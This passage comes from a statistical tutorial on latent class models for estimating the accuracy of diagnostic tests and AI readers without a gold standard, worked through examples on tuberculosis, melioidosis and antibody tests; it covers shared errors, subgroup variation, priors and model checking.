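where sᵢ is the patient's trait, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and β measures how strongly the trait affects the test. If a test has a median sensitivity of 65% and β is 1, half of all ill patients have a sensitivity between 48% and 78%. A patient with a low value of the trait is likely to be missed by every test that depends on it.

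One trait can describe only some patterns of shared errors. Five sources form ten pairs, so five values of β have to account for ten correlations. In its usual form, the model also makes every correlation positive. Subtil and colleagues note that correlations can be negative when tests detect different subgroups of ill people. The way people enter a study can also make correlations negative. In KwaZulu-Natal, people without symptoms were in the sample because of a suspicious X-ray, so healthy participants without symptoms were more likely to have an abnormal X-ray than they would otherwise have been.

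The *multivariate probit* model is more flexible than the latent trait model. It treats each yes/no result as a hidden score that counts as positive above a threshold, and it estimates a separate correlation for every pair of scores. The false alarms in the example correspond to a correlation of about 0.75 between the hidden scores. *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy* (Cerullo, Pinkney and colleagues, 2025) describes the latent trait model as a restricted version of the probit model. With five sources, the probit model estimates 20 correlations, ten among the ill and ten among the healthy, while the latent trait model estimates ten values of β.

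### Equal fit, different accuracies

Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed that the data often cannot identify which of these many models is right. According to Subtil and colleagues' summary of the result, models with different assumptions about shared errors can fit the data equally well and still give different estimates of accuracy. A summary from the NIH, the US government's medical research agency, describes it as generally "nearly impossible to distinguish between competing models".

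The doubled AI reader gives an exact case. Here are two explanations of the same data from the home test and the two readers:

| | Readers share every error | Readers err independently |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 20% | 33% |
| AI readers, sensitivity / specificity | 85% / 80% | 100% / 100% |
| Home test, sensitivity / specificity | 70% / 95% | 38% / 92% |

Both columns predict the same frequency for every combination of results, so no amount of patient data could distinguish them. This differs from having more unknowns than frequencies, because each explanation alone can give definite estimates with narrow intervals if the analyst assumes in advance how the errors are related.

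Keddie and colleagues found a less extreme version in data on melioidosis, a bacterial infection, from 320 feverish adults in north-east Thailand. The patients had four blood tests for antibodies and a culture. Earlier researchers had fitted several models to these data, and Keddie and colleagues added one in which the four antibody tests could share errors among both the ill and the healthy. Across the six models, culture's estimated sensitivity ranged from 60% to 74%. (All of them assumed that culture never gives a false positive.)

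All five tests were positive in 69 patients. The independence model predicted 49 such patients and the new model 65, so the fit did provide some guidance in this case. When antibody tests share errors, more patients get the same result on every test than independence would predict, so comparing the observed and predicted counts of such patients is a useful first check. But it can only reject a model, and two models that pass may still give different accuracies.

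### How often the intervals are right

Simulations can measure coverage because the researchers choose the true accuracies. Keddie and colleagues simulated 500 people at a time, half of them ill, with four similar antibody tests and one culture. Every test had a median sensitivity of 65%. The specificity was 90% for the antibody tests and 99% for culture. The antibody tests shared errors among the ill, among the healthy, in both groups or in neither, while culture's errors were always independent of the others. For each case, they generated 1,000 datasets and fitted models with different assumptions. The table shows how often 95% credible intervals contained the true value for the estimates that suffered most:

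| Who shares errors in the data | Estimate | Model with independent errors | Model with sharing among the ill | Model with sharing in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ill | Culture's specificity | 8.3% | 96.9% | 96.7% |
| The ill | Antibody tests' sensitivity | 80.4% | 95.5% | 95.0% |
| The healthy | Culture's sensitivity | 81.0% | 79.1% | 99.2% |
| Both | Culture's specificity | 12.5% | 97.8% | 97.3% |

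Coverage is worst for culture, the only test that shared no errors with the others. If the antibody tests' errors were independent, about 4 of the 250 ill people would test negative on all four. In the simulation the tests depend on a common trait, so about 15 do. Culture detects about ten of these 15, but the independence model predicts only two or three, so it treats most of the others as culture's false alarms. The model thus underrates a good source for detecting cases that a group of related sources misses together. The same mechanism made a perfect source look unreliable beside two weak ones in the EM section.

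Treating culture as a perfect reference was even worse. The intervals for the antibody tests' specificity never contained the true value, even when no tests shared errors, because cases that culture missed were counted as healthy and their positive antibody results as false positives.

Allowing for shared errors among the ill when there were none reduced efficiency by at most 2%, and Keddie and colleagues recommend allowing for them even when researchers are unsure they exist. This advice suits their simulation, where half the people are ill and sensitivity is much lower than specificity. It would not have been enough in KwaZulu-Natal, where the model with shared errors only among the ill gave the worst result of all. They recommend the most general model when there is reason to suspect shared errors among both the ill and the healthy, but that model is harder to fit. Between 3% and 13% of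 its runs failed the convergence checks, and Keddie and colleagues left those runs out of the results.

### Finding out which sources share errors

When an analyst doesn't know which sources share errors, a common approach is to fit the independence model, compare each pair's observed correlation with the one the model predicts, and add a term for any pair with a large gap. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, tested this approach on 504,000 simulated datasets, covering 504 combinations of sample size, prevalence, test accuracy and correlation strength. Each dataset had four tests, and only the first two shared errors, only among the ill.

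The method flagged the correct pair in 12.1% of the datasets. It flagged the third and fourth tests, which were independent of each other, in 64.9%. Two chi-squared statistics that analysts use for the same purpose did no better.

For example, in one of their settings all four tests have a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, so without shared errors any two would agree on 82% of people. Shared errors raise the agreement between the first two tests to 87%. The independence model comes close to this, at 86%, by overestimating the accuracy of those two tests. To compensate, it underestimates the accuracy of the other two, so it predicts that they agree on 79% of people, when they actually agree on 82%. The larger gap between predicted and observed agreement is therefore between the two tests that don't share errors. An analyst who used that gap to locate the shared errors would add a shared-error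 term for the wrong pair and leave the original error in place.

The method works as intended when the independent tests are much better than the related ones. When the two related tests had 60% sensitivity and specificity and the two independent tests had 90%, it flagged the related pair every time and no other pair. The independence model's estimates were also unbiased there, because the two independent tests agreed with each other more than the related ones did. So the check gives the right answer mainly when the analyst could have relied on the independence model anyway.

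Checks for overall misfit were more useful, though far from reliable. The comparison of correlations detected a problem in 74.3% of the datasets, but in only 58.5% of those with 500 people. In the other datasets, an analyst would have had no reason to doubt the results, even though the estimates were often badly wrong. The independence model typically overestimated the sensitivity of the two related tests by about 9 percentage points, and in some settings by almost 40. Its 95% intervals for these sensitivities contained the true value about 18% of the time. With 5,000 people, coverage fell to about 5% because the intervals were narrower around estimates that were still biased.

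### Choosing a model for shared errors

Knowing how the sources work is therefore a better starting point than searching the data. Two tests for the same antibody are likely to share errors, as are two programs that read the same image. Some questionnaires share questions. The PHQ-9, a nine-question depression questionnaire, contains both questions of the shorter PHQ-2, so a misjudged answer to either one affects both scores.

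The choice of model matters even when the analyst knows which sources are related. Cerullo and colleagues compared the latent trait and probit models on simulated data with five tests, a prevalence of 20%, and either 300 or 3,000 people. When the correlations varied a lot between pairs of tests, the latent trait model failed, and in some cases it did worse than a model that assumes independence. The probit model performed best overall.

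The priors made a large difference too. In one set of simulations the tests' errors were independent, so the ideal model was the simplest. The table adds the typical error in sensitivity to the typical error in specificity, in percentage points:

| Model | 300 people | 3,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 8.8 | 2.9 |
| Probit, correlations centred on zero | 8.7 | 3.7 to 4.1 |
| Latent trait | 11.6 to 13.1 | 3.3 to 3.8 |
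| Probit, correlations forced to be positive | 12.1 to 14.0 | 5.1 to 5.3 |

Although most shared errors are positive, forcing the correlations to be positive causes bias when the true correlations are zero, because every estimate then errs in the same direction and the errors add up. With 3,000 people, the 95% intervals from the forced version contained the true value only 82% to 84% of the time.

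Cerullo and colleagues also found that shared errors matter less when the sources are very sensitive. If each test detects about 90% of cases, nearly all ill people test positive on most tests, so correlations between the tests have little effect on the pattern of results. At sensitivities of 55% to 70%, which are typical of many tests for infections, the pattern depends heavily on the correlations, and mistakes about them cause errors in the accuracy estimates.

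Okkaoglu and colleagues' 2026 simulations of log-linear models also suggest that model fit is not a reliable guide to whether accuracy estimates are right. They based their simulated data on studies of HIV, visceral leishmaniasis (a parasitic disease) and childhood tuberculosis, plus Keddie and colleagues' melioidosis scenario. In the HIV data, two of the four tests detected more than 99% of cases. The independence model fitted these data badly, with a misfit score between 54 and 79 where a good fit would score about 15, but its accuracy estimates were unbiased.

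In the other three scenarios, log-linear models with terms for the right pairs reduced the bias considerably but did not eliminate it. For childhood tuberculosis, with 2,000 simulated children, the model overestimated culture's sensitivity by 7 percentage points on average, even when it had the same form as the model that generated the data. The bias shrank substantially with 5,000 children. Estimating shared-error terms requires many ill patients, and at a prevalence of about 25%, 2,000 children include only about 500.

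Okkaoglu and colleagues' priors that pull small terms towards zero worked better when the model allowed shared errors only among the ill. The accuracy estimates were then nearly as good as when the right pairs were specified, and the intervals tended to cover the truth more than 95% of the time. The priors were much less reliable at identifying the related pairs. With 2,000 people, they identified the one related pair in the HIV scenario every time, about half of the pairs in the leishmaniasis and tuberculosis scenarios, and 13% to 15% in the melioidosis scenario, where errors were shared among both people with the disease and people without it.

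In practice, the choice of model may depend on computing time. On one simulated dataset of 2,000 people, the log-linear model took about 1.3 seconds to fit, a covariance model 4.1 seconds and a latent trait model 50.7 minutes. Cerullo and colleagues wrote faster software for the latent trait and probit models so they could run enough simulations to compare them.

### Panels of AI models

The two versions of CAD4TB in KwaZulu-Natal are a small panel of AI models with the same developer and purpose. Measurements on language models suggest that errors also overlap between models from different companies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* reports that nine judges were worth about two independent votes. By a standard formula, *n* equally correlated votes are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation, so an average correlation of about 0.44 would reduce nine votes to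 two.

In *IFRS Compliance Verification*, Akasukpe, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how often three models agreed, though on accounting questions rather than medical ones. They asked GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all released in 2025, whether passages from companies' financial reports met particular accounting rules. The possible answers were "complied", "not complied" and "not applicable". The three models gave the same answer on 55.8% of 20,000 items, split two to one on 44.0%, and gave three different answers on 0.2%.

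Human analysts then labelled nearly all the items on which the models had disagreed. On those items, the best single model scored 71.3% on a measure that combines precision and recall across the three answers, and a majority vote scored 67.1%. The vote did worse because each model had its own systematic bias. GPT-4.1, for example, answered "not complied" too often, and when a biased model and another model agree on a wrong answer, they can outvote a third that is right. A classifier that read both the text and the models' answers scored 81.7%, but it had to be trained on the human labels.

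These figures don't measure errors that all three models made together. Akasukpe and colleagues accepted the 11,161 unanimous answers as correct labels without having people check them. This is a reasonable way to save work if the models' errors are independent. If each model were independently wrong 20% of the time, all three would be wrong on 0.8% of the items, and they would rarely choose the same wrong answer. But if some passages mislead every model in the same way, the unanimous answers will include those errors, and neither a vote nor the Dawid–Skene model can detect them. These shared errors are more dangerous than disagreements, which are easy to see and send to a person.

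The same limit applies to a panel that reads X-rays. Suppose 5% of healthy people have lungs that every AI reader reports as diseased, perhaps because of scars from an old infection. Then at least 5% of healthy people get a unanimous positive reading, so its likelihood ratio can't exceed 1 / 0.05 = 20, however many readers the panel has. For the patient with the symptom and a negative home test, a unanimous positive reading would raise the probability of disease to at most 76%. Treating five readers like the one in the running example as independent would give 99.5%.

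## When a source's accuracy changes from patient to patient

Most of the models so far give each source one sensitivity and one specificity for all patients. Those figures are averages over the people in the study, so for a particular patient they can be wrong by much more than their intervals suggest.

### Stage of disease

An antibody test cannot detect an infection before the body has made antibodies, so its sensitivity depends on when the patient is tested. Donnat and colleagues list the sensitivities reported for home COVID-19 antibody tests: 70% in people without symptoms, 80% at 2–10 days after symptoms begin, 93% at 11–20 days and 99% from 21 days. In *Evaluation of Commercial Rapid Lateral Flow Tests, Alone or in Combination*, Fischer, Fischer and colleagues (2021) tried six rapid antibody tests on stored plasma. The tests detected 18.8–40.6% of samples taken within three days of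 the first symptoms and 80.3–96.4% of those taken after more than 14 days.

The stage changes what a negative result is worth. Take the person from the antibody study's example whose questionnaire alone gives a 74% probability of infection, and keep the test's specificity at 95%:

| Time since first symptoms | Test's sensitivity | Probability of infection after a negative test |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 days | 19–41% | 65–71% |
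| 2–10 days | 80% | 38% |
| 11–20 days | 93% | 18% |
| 21 days or more | 99% | 3% |

A negative test two days after exposure barely lowers the probability of infection, while the same result a month later nearly rules it out. A model that assumes a single sensitivity has to give both results the same weight.

Variation of this kind also produces shared errors. Suppose two antibody tests each detect 30% of infections early on and 95% later, and half of infected people take both tests early while the rest take both later. Each test misses 37.5% of infections overall, so if their errors were independent, both would miss 14% of infected people. Both actually miss about 25%, because both are more likely to miss early cases. If the record shows the day of testing, the model can account for it, and the extra agreement disappears.

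Donnat and colleagues compare the test's estimated accuracy with the manufacturers' figures separately for people without symptoms, people at 2–10 days and people at 11–20 days. The estimates differed most from the manufacturers' figures for people without symptoms. There were only about 42 positive tests across the groups, so each comparison is based on very few infections.

### Age, and one older patient

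In the South African tuberculosis survey, Keter and colleagues let the accuracy of the X-ray readings depend on age, sex and HIV status. Specificity fell steeply with age:

| Age | Radiologist, specificity | Older CAD4TB, specificity | Newer CAD4TB, specificity | Newer CAD4TB, sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15–29 | 86.8% | 93.7% | 95.8% | 79.7% |
| 30–49 | 65.2% | 82.4% | 83.7% | 81.0% |
| 50–69 | 59.4% | 76.6% | 78.6% | 83.5% |
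| 70 and over | 55.5% | 63.9% | 69.7% | 81.2% |
| Everyone | 66.7% | 80.0% | 82.5% | 81.1% |

The newer software wrongly flags about 4 in 100 healthy people under 30 and 30 in 100 of those aged 70 or more. The radiologist shows the same decline, so the likely cause is in the lungs rather than the software: the old scars and chronic disease behind many false alarms build up over a lifetime. (All these specificities are probably lower than they would be in the whole district, because people with no symptoms and a clear X-ray never entered the analysis.)

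Suppose a 75-year-old comes to a clinic where 20% of such patients have tuberculosis, and the newer software flags the X-ray. The pooled figures for all patients give a likelihood ratio of 0.811 / 0.175 = 4.6 and a 54% probability of tuberculosis. The figures for people aged 70 and over give a ratio of 0.812 / 0.303 = 2.7 and a probability of 40%. For a 25-year-old with the same prior and flag, the probability is 83%, but the pooled figures again give 54%.

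The pooled specificity has a 95% interval of 81.4% to 83.6%, which puts the older patient's probability after a positive reading between 52% and 55%. The much wider interval for the pooled sensitivity gives 50% to 56%. Both ranges exclude the correct value of 40%, so the error can't be seen from the intervals. The error is much smaller after a negative reading, when the older patient's probability is 6% with the right figures and 5% with the pooled ones.

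Analysts can make matters worse by letting age affect only the prevalence. The newer software flags 30.7% of people aged 70 and over. If it flags 17.5% of healthy people and 81.1% of people with the disease at every age, the implied prevalence in this group is (30.7 − 17.5) / (81.1 − 17.5) = 21%. Keter and colleagues estimate 0.7%. Among people under 30, the software flags fewer than 5%, so the same calculation gives a negative prevalence.

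### A new version of the software

An AI source can also change when its software is updated. In *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*, Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025) ran two versions of this commercial X-ray reader on the same images. The images came from 2,708 people screened for tuberculosis in Ho Chi Minh City, 280 of whom had a positive sputum test.

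| Version | Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1.0.0 | 0.217 | 90.4% | 45.8% |
| 3.9.0.1 | 0.217 | 96.4% | 23.1% |
| 3.9.0.1 | 0.480 | 90.4% | 43.2% |

The newer version was slightly better at ranking patients, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.78 against 0.76. But it gave higher scores to almost everyone, and the median rose from 0.35 to 0.61. A clinic that updated the software and kept its threshold would send 36% more people for sputum tests and find 7% more tuberculosis. Moving the threshold to 0.480 restored the old performance.

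The update changes how much weight a model that combines sources should give a positive reading. A positive reading multiplied the odds of tuberculosis by 1.67 before the update and by 1.25 after it. A model fitted to data from both periods will learn an average that fits neither. The simplest protection is to record the software version and treat each version as a separate source, although the new version then starts with no history. Codlin and colleagues complain that developers give users little guidance on what has changed, and point out that screening programmes are unlikely to run two versions side by side.

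The ranking improved only for people who had had tuberculosis before. The area under the curve rose from 0.67 to 0.73 for them and stayed at 0.81 for everyone else. So even a correction for the version would need to differ between patients.

### Letting the error rates vary

The direct remedy is to make each error rate a function of recorded traits. Keter and colleagues used a probit regression, which in simplified form is

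specificity = Φ(a + effect of age group + effect of sex + effect of HIV status)

where Φ turns any number into a probability. With four age groups, two sexes and two HIV categories there are 16 kinds of people. The formula describes them with six numbers per source, on the assumption that, on the scale inside Φ, age has the same effect in men and women and in people with and without HIV.

Even so, there were few cases of tuberculosis to estimate from. At the estimated prevalence of 0.9%, only about 45 of the 4,960 people analysed had the disease, or about three for each of the 16 kinds. Of the 790 people aged 70 and over, perhaps six had it. For the newer software in that age group, the interval for specificity is 66.7% to 72.7%, while the interval for sensitivity is 60.0% to 94.0%. Keter and colleagues had already merged ten-year age bands into wider ones to avoid overfitting, but they still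 call the subgroup estimates highly unstable.

*Partial pooling* is a compromise between one rate for everyone and a separate rate for each group. It treats the groups' rates as draws from a common distribution, and pulls each group's estimate towards the overall average by an amount that depends on how much data the group has. In the simplest version, a group's own result gets the weight

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

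where τ is the standard deviation of the true rates between groups and σ is the group's own standard error. Suppose that the average sensitivity is 80% and that τ is 10 percentage points. In a group with six ill people, of whom the test detected three, σ is about 16 points and w is 0.27, so the estimate is 72% instead of 50%. If the group had 100 ill people and the test detected 50, w would be 0.86 and the estimate 54%.

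This prevents extreme estimates for small groups but adds some bias for a group that really is unusual. It also needs enough groups to estimate τ, and four age bands give only a rough estimate. In a latent class model, nobody knows which six people are ill, so the group's own evidence is weaker than the formula suggests.

Traits that nobody recorded need another approach. GLAD, which Whitehill and colleagues published in 2009 for combining image labels from many people, gives each source an ability α and each case an easiness β:

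P(source is right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ))

A reader with an ability of 2 is right 98% of the time on an image with an easiness of 2, and 62% of the time on one with an easiness of 0.25. If both answers are equally likely beforehand, agreement among three such readers makes their answer nearly certain on the easy image but gives it odds of only 4.5 to 1 on the hard one.

However, GLAD has to estimate difficulty from the votes, and every new patient adds another unknown. In the South African data, each patient's difficulty would be estimated from six yes/no results. GLAD also assumes that a competent reader is right at least half the time on even the hardest case. An old scar that makes every reader wrongly answer "tuberculosis" violates this assumption, and because the readers agree, the model will treat the image as easy. The latent trait models of the previous section require less estimation,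 because they estimate how much the trait varies between patients and average over it, rather than estimating each patient's value.

### A laboratory figure as a prior

When the data can't determine a source's accuracy, the estimate depends on the prior, so choosing a prior means claiming how accurate the source is for these patients in these conditions. Many published accuracy figures describe other conditions. *SARS-CoV-2 lateral flow assays* (Moshe, Daunt and colleagues, 2021) reports tests of the AbC-19 rapid antibody kit in a laboratory and a clinic. In the laboratory, the kit detected antibodies in all 192 positive samples of stored serum. In the clinic, 48 people with laboratory-confirmed antibodies pricked their own fingers and ran the test under supervision, and the kit detected antibodies in 33 of them (69%). When technicians ran the kit on serum from the same 48 people, 44 tested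 positive, so most of the shortfall came from using finger-prick blood.

Unsupervised use at home may lower accuracy further. *Multidisciplinary assessment of the Abbott BinaxNOW SARS-CoV-2 point-of-care antigen test* found a sensitivity of 57% when patients or their carers ran a swab test and 74% when trained staff did, although the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

Suppose a manufacturer advertises a result like 192 out of 192, and an analyst enters it as a prior. Added to a flat prior, it gives Beta(193, 1), which implies that the sensitivity is almost certainly above 98%. The analyst then studies 65 people, each with a 74% probability of infection from the questionnaire. In fact 48 of them have been infected, and the home test detects 33 of those, as in the clinic. The 17 who have not been infected all test negative. For simplicity, the specificity is known to be 99.8%. Of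 the 32 people who test negative, 15 (47%) have been infected.

| Prior for the sensitivity | 95% interval for the sensitivity | 95% interval for a person with a negative test |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 52% to 84% | 32% to 58% |
| Beta(8, 2), mean 80% | 57% to 87% | 28% to 56% |
| Beta(193, 1), mean 99.5% | 97% to 100% | 0% to 7% |
| *Truth* | *69%* | *47%* |

The tight prior gives by far the narrowest intervals, and they are the only ones that miss the truth. If the test detects 99.5% of infections, a negative result cuts a person's probability of infection from 74% to under 2%, so the model counts nearly all 32 people who tested negative as uninfected. It therefore doesn't count the 15 missed infections as misses, and they don't lower its sensitivity estimate.

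Labels would correct the estimate only slowly. If the analyst knew who had been infected, the 15 misses would lower it to 93%, with an interval of 90% to 96%. Lowering it below 75% would take labels for about 760 infected people. The Beta(8, 2) prior is also optimistic, but it has so little weight that the data correct it. Analysts who have only laboratory figures should therefore give them much less weight than the number of samples suggests.

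A very high figure can still be a sound prior when good evidence supports it. Keter and colleagues centred their prior for the specificity of culture on 99.9%, based on earlier published studies.

### What the hidden class contains

A latent class model has no data on who has the disease. It divides patients into groups that explain why the sources agree, and the analyst names the groups. Sputum tests tend to agree when the sample contains many bacteria, and X-ray readers tend to agree when the lungs show damage. Keter and colleagues represent the amount of bacteria and the lung damage as two separate but related unrecorded quantities. Neither is quite what a doctor means by tuberculosis that needs treatment.

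*PET–CT benchmarked detection and 5-year progression of asymptomatic tuberculosis* (Esmail, Thienemann and colleagues, 2026) shows how far apart the definitions can be. The researchers followed 250 adults in Cape Town for a median of 4.7 years. The participants had no symptoms but lived with someone who had drug-resistant tuberculosis. At the start, everyone had a PET–CT scan, which shows lung structure and how active the tissue is, and gave sputum, with help if they could not cough any up.

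At the start, 29 people had scans consistent with tuberculosis, but sputum confirmed it in only six, four of whom needed cultures of induced samples. Over the whole study, 18 people received treatment, including 12 of those 29 and six whose first scan had not looked like active tuberculosis. Some of the 17 untreated people with suspicious scans probably had old scars, since 14 of the 29 had had tuberculosis before.

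The number of people with tuberculosis at the start could be 6, 18 or 29, depending on whether tuberculosis means bacteria in the sputum, disease that later led to treatment, or visible lesions. Treatment is not an independent check on the scans, because the clinics could see the scan reports when they decided whom to treat. However, 16 of the 18 treated people also had bacteriological confirmation.

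The accuracy of an AI reader depends on the definition too. Esmail and colleagues ran three products on the first chest X-rays and scored them against two benchmarks:

| Benchmark | CAD4TB | qXR | Lunit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan consistent with tuberculosis | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Scan consistent with active or inactive tuberculosis, plus bacteria found at any time in the study | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

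These are areas under the ROC curve, and with 29 and 12 positive cases their intervals are wide and overlap. The scores also rose with the size of the largest lesion (correlations of 0.56 to 0.61). Several AI readers may therefore agree partly because of lesion size, and a model built mainly on such readers would tend to find a class of people with large lesions. At the usual thresholds, the three products missed eight to ten of the 18 people who were treated. Some of those people may have had nothing visible yet, since 12 of the 18 diagnoses were made later, after a median of 32 months.

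Clinicians cannot detect this problem from a credible interval. A 90% estimate may be a very accurate probability that the patient belongs to the class, yet a poor guide to whether the patient needs treatment.

Adding classes to the model is one way to keep the meanings apart. MacLean, Kohli and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian latent class analysis produced diagnostic accuracy estimates that were more interpretable*, studied tuberculosis outside the lungs in patients at a New Delhi hospital. Three of their four tests detect the bacterium itself. The fourth detects a sign that other diseases can also cause, such as a raised level of the enzyme adenosine deaminase (ADA). Their model has four classes: tuberculosis with and without the sign, and no tuberculosis with and without it.

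For tuberculosis of the lymph nodes and of the brain's lining (meningitis), a two-class model gave nearly the same results as the four-class model. For tuberculosis of the membrane around the lungs (pleuritis), the two-class model's "disease" class seemed to include everyone with either tuberculosis or raised ADA. The four-class model estimated the ADA test's specificity at 74.7% for tuberculosis and 86.8% for raised ADA, so about half of the test's apparent false positives for tuberculosis had correctly detected raised ADA.

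### Composite reference standards

Many researchers avoid hidden classes and define the disease by a rule, called a *composite reference standard*, such as "at least two of these four tests are positive". Its great advantage is that everyone can see what it means. Two hospitals that apply the same rule to the same results get the same diagnoses, without priors or assumptions about shared errors. The meaning of a hidden class, by contrast, can shift when the analyst adds a source or allows a different pair of sources to share errors, as happened when the estimated prevalence in KwaZulu-Natal fell from 20.5% to 1.1%.

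The drawback is that the usual rules treat every component as equally good. Under an "any positive" rule, each added test produces more false alarms. Six independent tests, each with a specificity of 95%, will flag 26% of healthy people. The rules also give only a yes or no. In MacLean and colleagues' data, four patients with suspected pleuritis were positive on ADA and on Xpert, a DNA test, but negative on culture and microscopy. They count as ill if the rule requires one or two positive tests, and as healthy if it requires three or four. Under the latent class model, each has an estimated 54% probability of disease, with an interval from 5% to 92%.

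The choice of rule also affects a new test's estimated accuracy. The hospital's original study used several composites, and Xpert's sensitivity for meningitis was 33%, 50%, 70% or 100%, depending on the rule. A rule that requires all four tests, including Xpert, to be positive must give 100%. The latent class estimate was 53%, with an interval from 36% to 73%.

MacLean and colleagues also used their model to estimate the accuracy of the rules themselves:

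| Positive tests required | Lymph nodes, sensitivity / specificity | Meningitis, sensitivity / specificity |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 99.8% / 83.9% | 95.0% / 88.3% |
| At least 2 | 97.1% / 99.6% | 64.4% / 98.8% |
| At least 3 | 81.8% / 100% | 44.4% / 100% |
| All 4 | 26.4% / 100% | 17.8% / 100% |

This comparison favours the model, because the model's own probabilities serve as the truth. The researchers hoped to use doctors' decisions as an outside check, expecting treatment to become more common as the estimated probability rose. But doctors treated nearly everyone with any positive test, including 26 of the 27 patients with suspected meningitis who were positive only on ADA and whose estimated probability was 33%. Treating them was reasonable because the disease kills so often, but the doctors' decisions therefore provide little evidence about whether the 33% is right.

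For the lymph nodes, the simple rule "at least two positive tests" is close to perfect even by the model's estimates, so it is hard to improve on. No rule does well for meningitis, where the three tests for the bacterium have sensitivities between 28% and 61%. There, the model's wide intervals reflect the uncertainty better than any yes-or-no diagnosis.

A rule can also make the same errors as the source under test. Codlin and colleagues suggest that future collections of X-rays for testing AI readers use a composite of radiological and laboratory results. That would catch cases that the sputum test misses. But a human reader and an AI reader can mistake the same old scar for active disease, and the composite would then count the AI reader's false alarm as correct.

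## Checking the bounds with no labels, or with a few

A composite rule is easy to check by hand, but a latent class model's answer depends on assumptions about priors, shared errors and steady accuracy that the test results alone cannot confirm. An analyst without labels can test the whole model in several ways, though a wrong model can pass all of them.

### Comparing predicted and observed results

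A fitted model predicts how many patients should show each pattern of results, and the analyst can compare that with the actual count. The usual summary is Pearson's chi-squared statistic:

χ² = sum over patterns of (observed − predicted)² / predicted

Of the melioidosis patients, 69 were positive on all five tests. The independence model predicts 49, which adds 20² / 49 = 8.2 to the chi-squared sum, while the shared-error model predicts 65, which adds 0.2. With four yes/no sources that err independently, six frequencies are left over for the check, and a correct model gives a total above 12.6 only about one time in 20.

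Okkaoglu and colleagues applied this check to simulated datasets in which two of the four diagnostic tests shared errors that the model ignored. It detected a misfit in 68% of the datasets, ranging from 51% with 500 people to 81% with 5,000. A misfit doesn't show which assumption failed, and the statistical tests for finding the related pair usually pick the wrong one. With only three sources, fitting the model uses up all the observed frequencies, so the check can't detect a misfit.

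Failure to converge can also be a warning. In one setting, only 62% of the fits converged, apparently because separate runs of the sampler settled on different error rates that fitted about equally well. An analyst who reruns the software until it converges may be choosing one of those sets of error rates at random.

### Changing the assumptions

The second check is to refit the model under other plausible assumptions and see how much the answer changes. In the running example, the analyst assumes that the symptom and the AI reader err independently in healthy people. But bronchitis could cause both a cough and an abnormal X-ray, so both might be positive slightly more often than if their errors were independent. The table shows the solution when the analyst adds a small covariance to the probability that both are positive in a healthy person.

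| Assumed covariance | Prevalence | Home test's sensitivity | Example patient's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 24% | 60% | 64% |
| 0 | 20% | 70% | 40% |
| +0.01 | 15% | 89% | 11% |

All three rows reproduce the frequency of every pattern exactly, so we could not tell them apart with any number of patients. A covariance of 0.01 is also small, and in the last row it corresponds to a correlation of 0.05 between the two sources' false alarms. A doctor who treats patients whose probability of disease is above 30% would treat this patient under two of the assumptions but not the third.

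*Community-acquired pneumonia identification from electronic health records* varies the structure in this way. It first assumes that four algorithms for finding pneumonia in hospital records err independently. It then allows the errors of the algorithm based on diagnosis codes to be correlated with those of the one based on the stated reason for treatment and with those of the one based on radiology.

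Priors need the same sensitivity analysis. In the previous section's antibody-test example, replacing a flat prior with the manufacturer's figure moved the interval for a person with a negative test from 32–58% to 0–7%. Sensitivity analysis shows when a conclusion depends on one choice, but it covers only the alternatives the analyst thought of and doesn't show which of them is right.

### Leaving out one source

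An analyst with four or more sources can drop each source in turn and refit the model to the rest. Suppose the running example includes a second version of the AI reader that always agrees with the first, and the analyst assumes that all four sources err independently.

| Source left out | Prevalence | Home test's sensitivity | Example patient's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 38% | 100% |
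| Either version of the AI reader | 20% | 70% | 40% |
| Symptom | 33% | 38% | 100% |
| Home test | 33% | not estimated | 100% |

Dropping one of the two readers makes the estimates jump, which is a good reason to suspect that the readers are related. But two of the four refits put the prevalence at 20% and the other two at 33%, so the disagreement alone doesn't show which answer is right. The check would miss the problem if there were three versions of the reader, because dropping any one of them would leave two that always agree. The analyst would then have to drop all three at once, which requires knowing that they are related.

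### Simulating from the fitted model

To estimate coverage, the analyst treats the fitted error rates as true, simulates many datasets of the same size, refits the model to each, and counts how often the intervals contain the rates that generated the data. Okkaoglu and colleagues calculated that measuring a proportion near 80% to within 2.5 percentage points takes 983 simulated datasets, and they used 1,000.

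This simulation can reveal that the study is too small, that the priors pull the estimates away from the truth, or that the software sometimes swaps "ill" and "healthy". It can't reveal that the model is wrong, because the simulated patients obey the model's assumptions. With the doubled reader, the analyst would simulate populations with a prevalence of 33%, and the intervals would contain 33% about 95% of the time. But in a study of 1,000 patients, the intervals would almost never contain the real prevalence of 20%.

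A more demanding version of the check is to simulate data from one model and fit a different one, as Keddie and colleagues did with shared errors. This measures how much harm a particular modeling mistake would do.

### Fixing some true states in EM

Labels can expose a mistake that all of these checks miss. In KwaZulu-Natal, the independence model estimated tuberculosis prevalence at 18.6%. If a perfectly accurate test had existed, giving it to 100 randomly chosen participants would have found about one case instead of the 19 that the model predicted.

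Labels can also be used in the fitting. For a labelled patient, EM's E-step keeps the probability of disease at 1 or 0 in every round. The M-step counts labelled and unlabelled patients together, as before. The labels identify which class is the ill one, and they can narrow the estimates when the test results alone fit a range of values. With only the home test and the AI reader, any prevalence from 11% to 47% fits the data. Labels for a hundred randomly chosen patients would, on their own, narrow that to roughly 12–28%.

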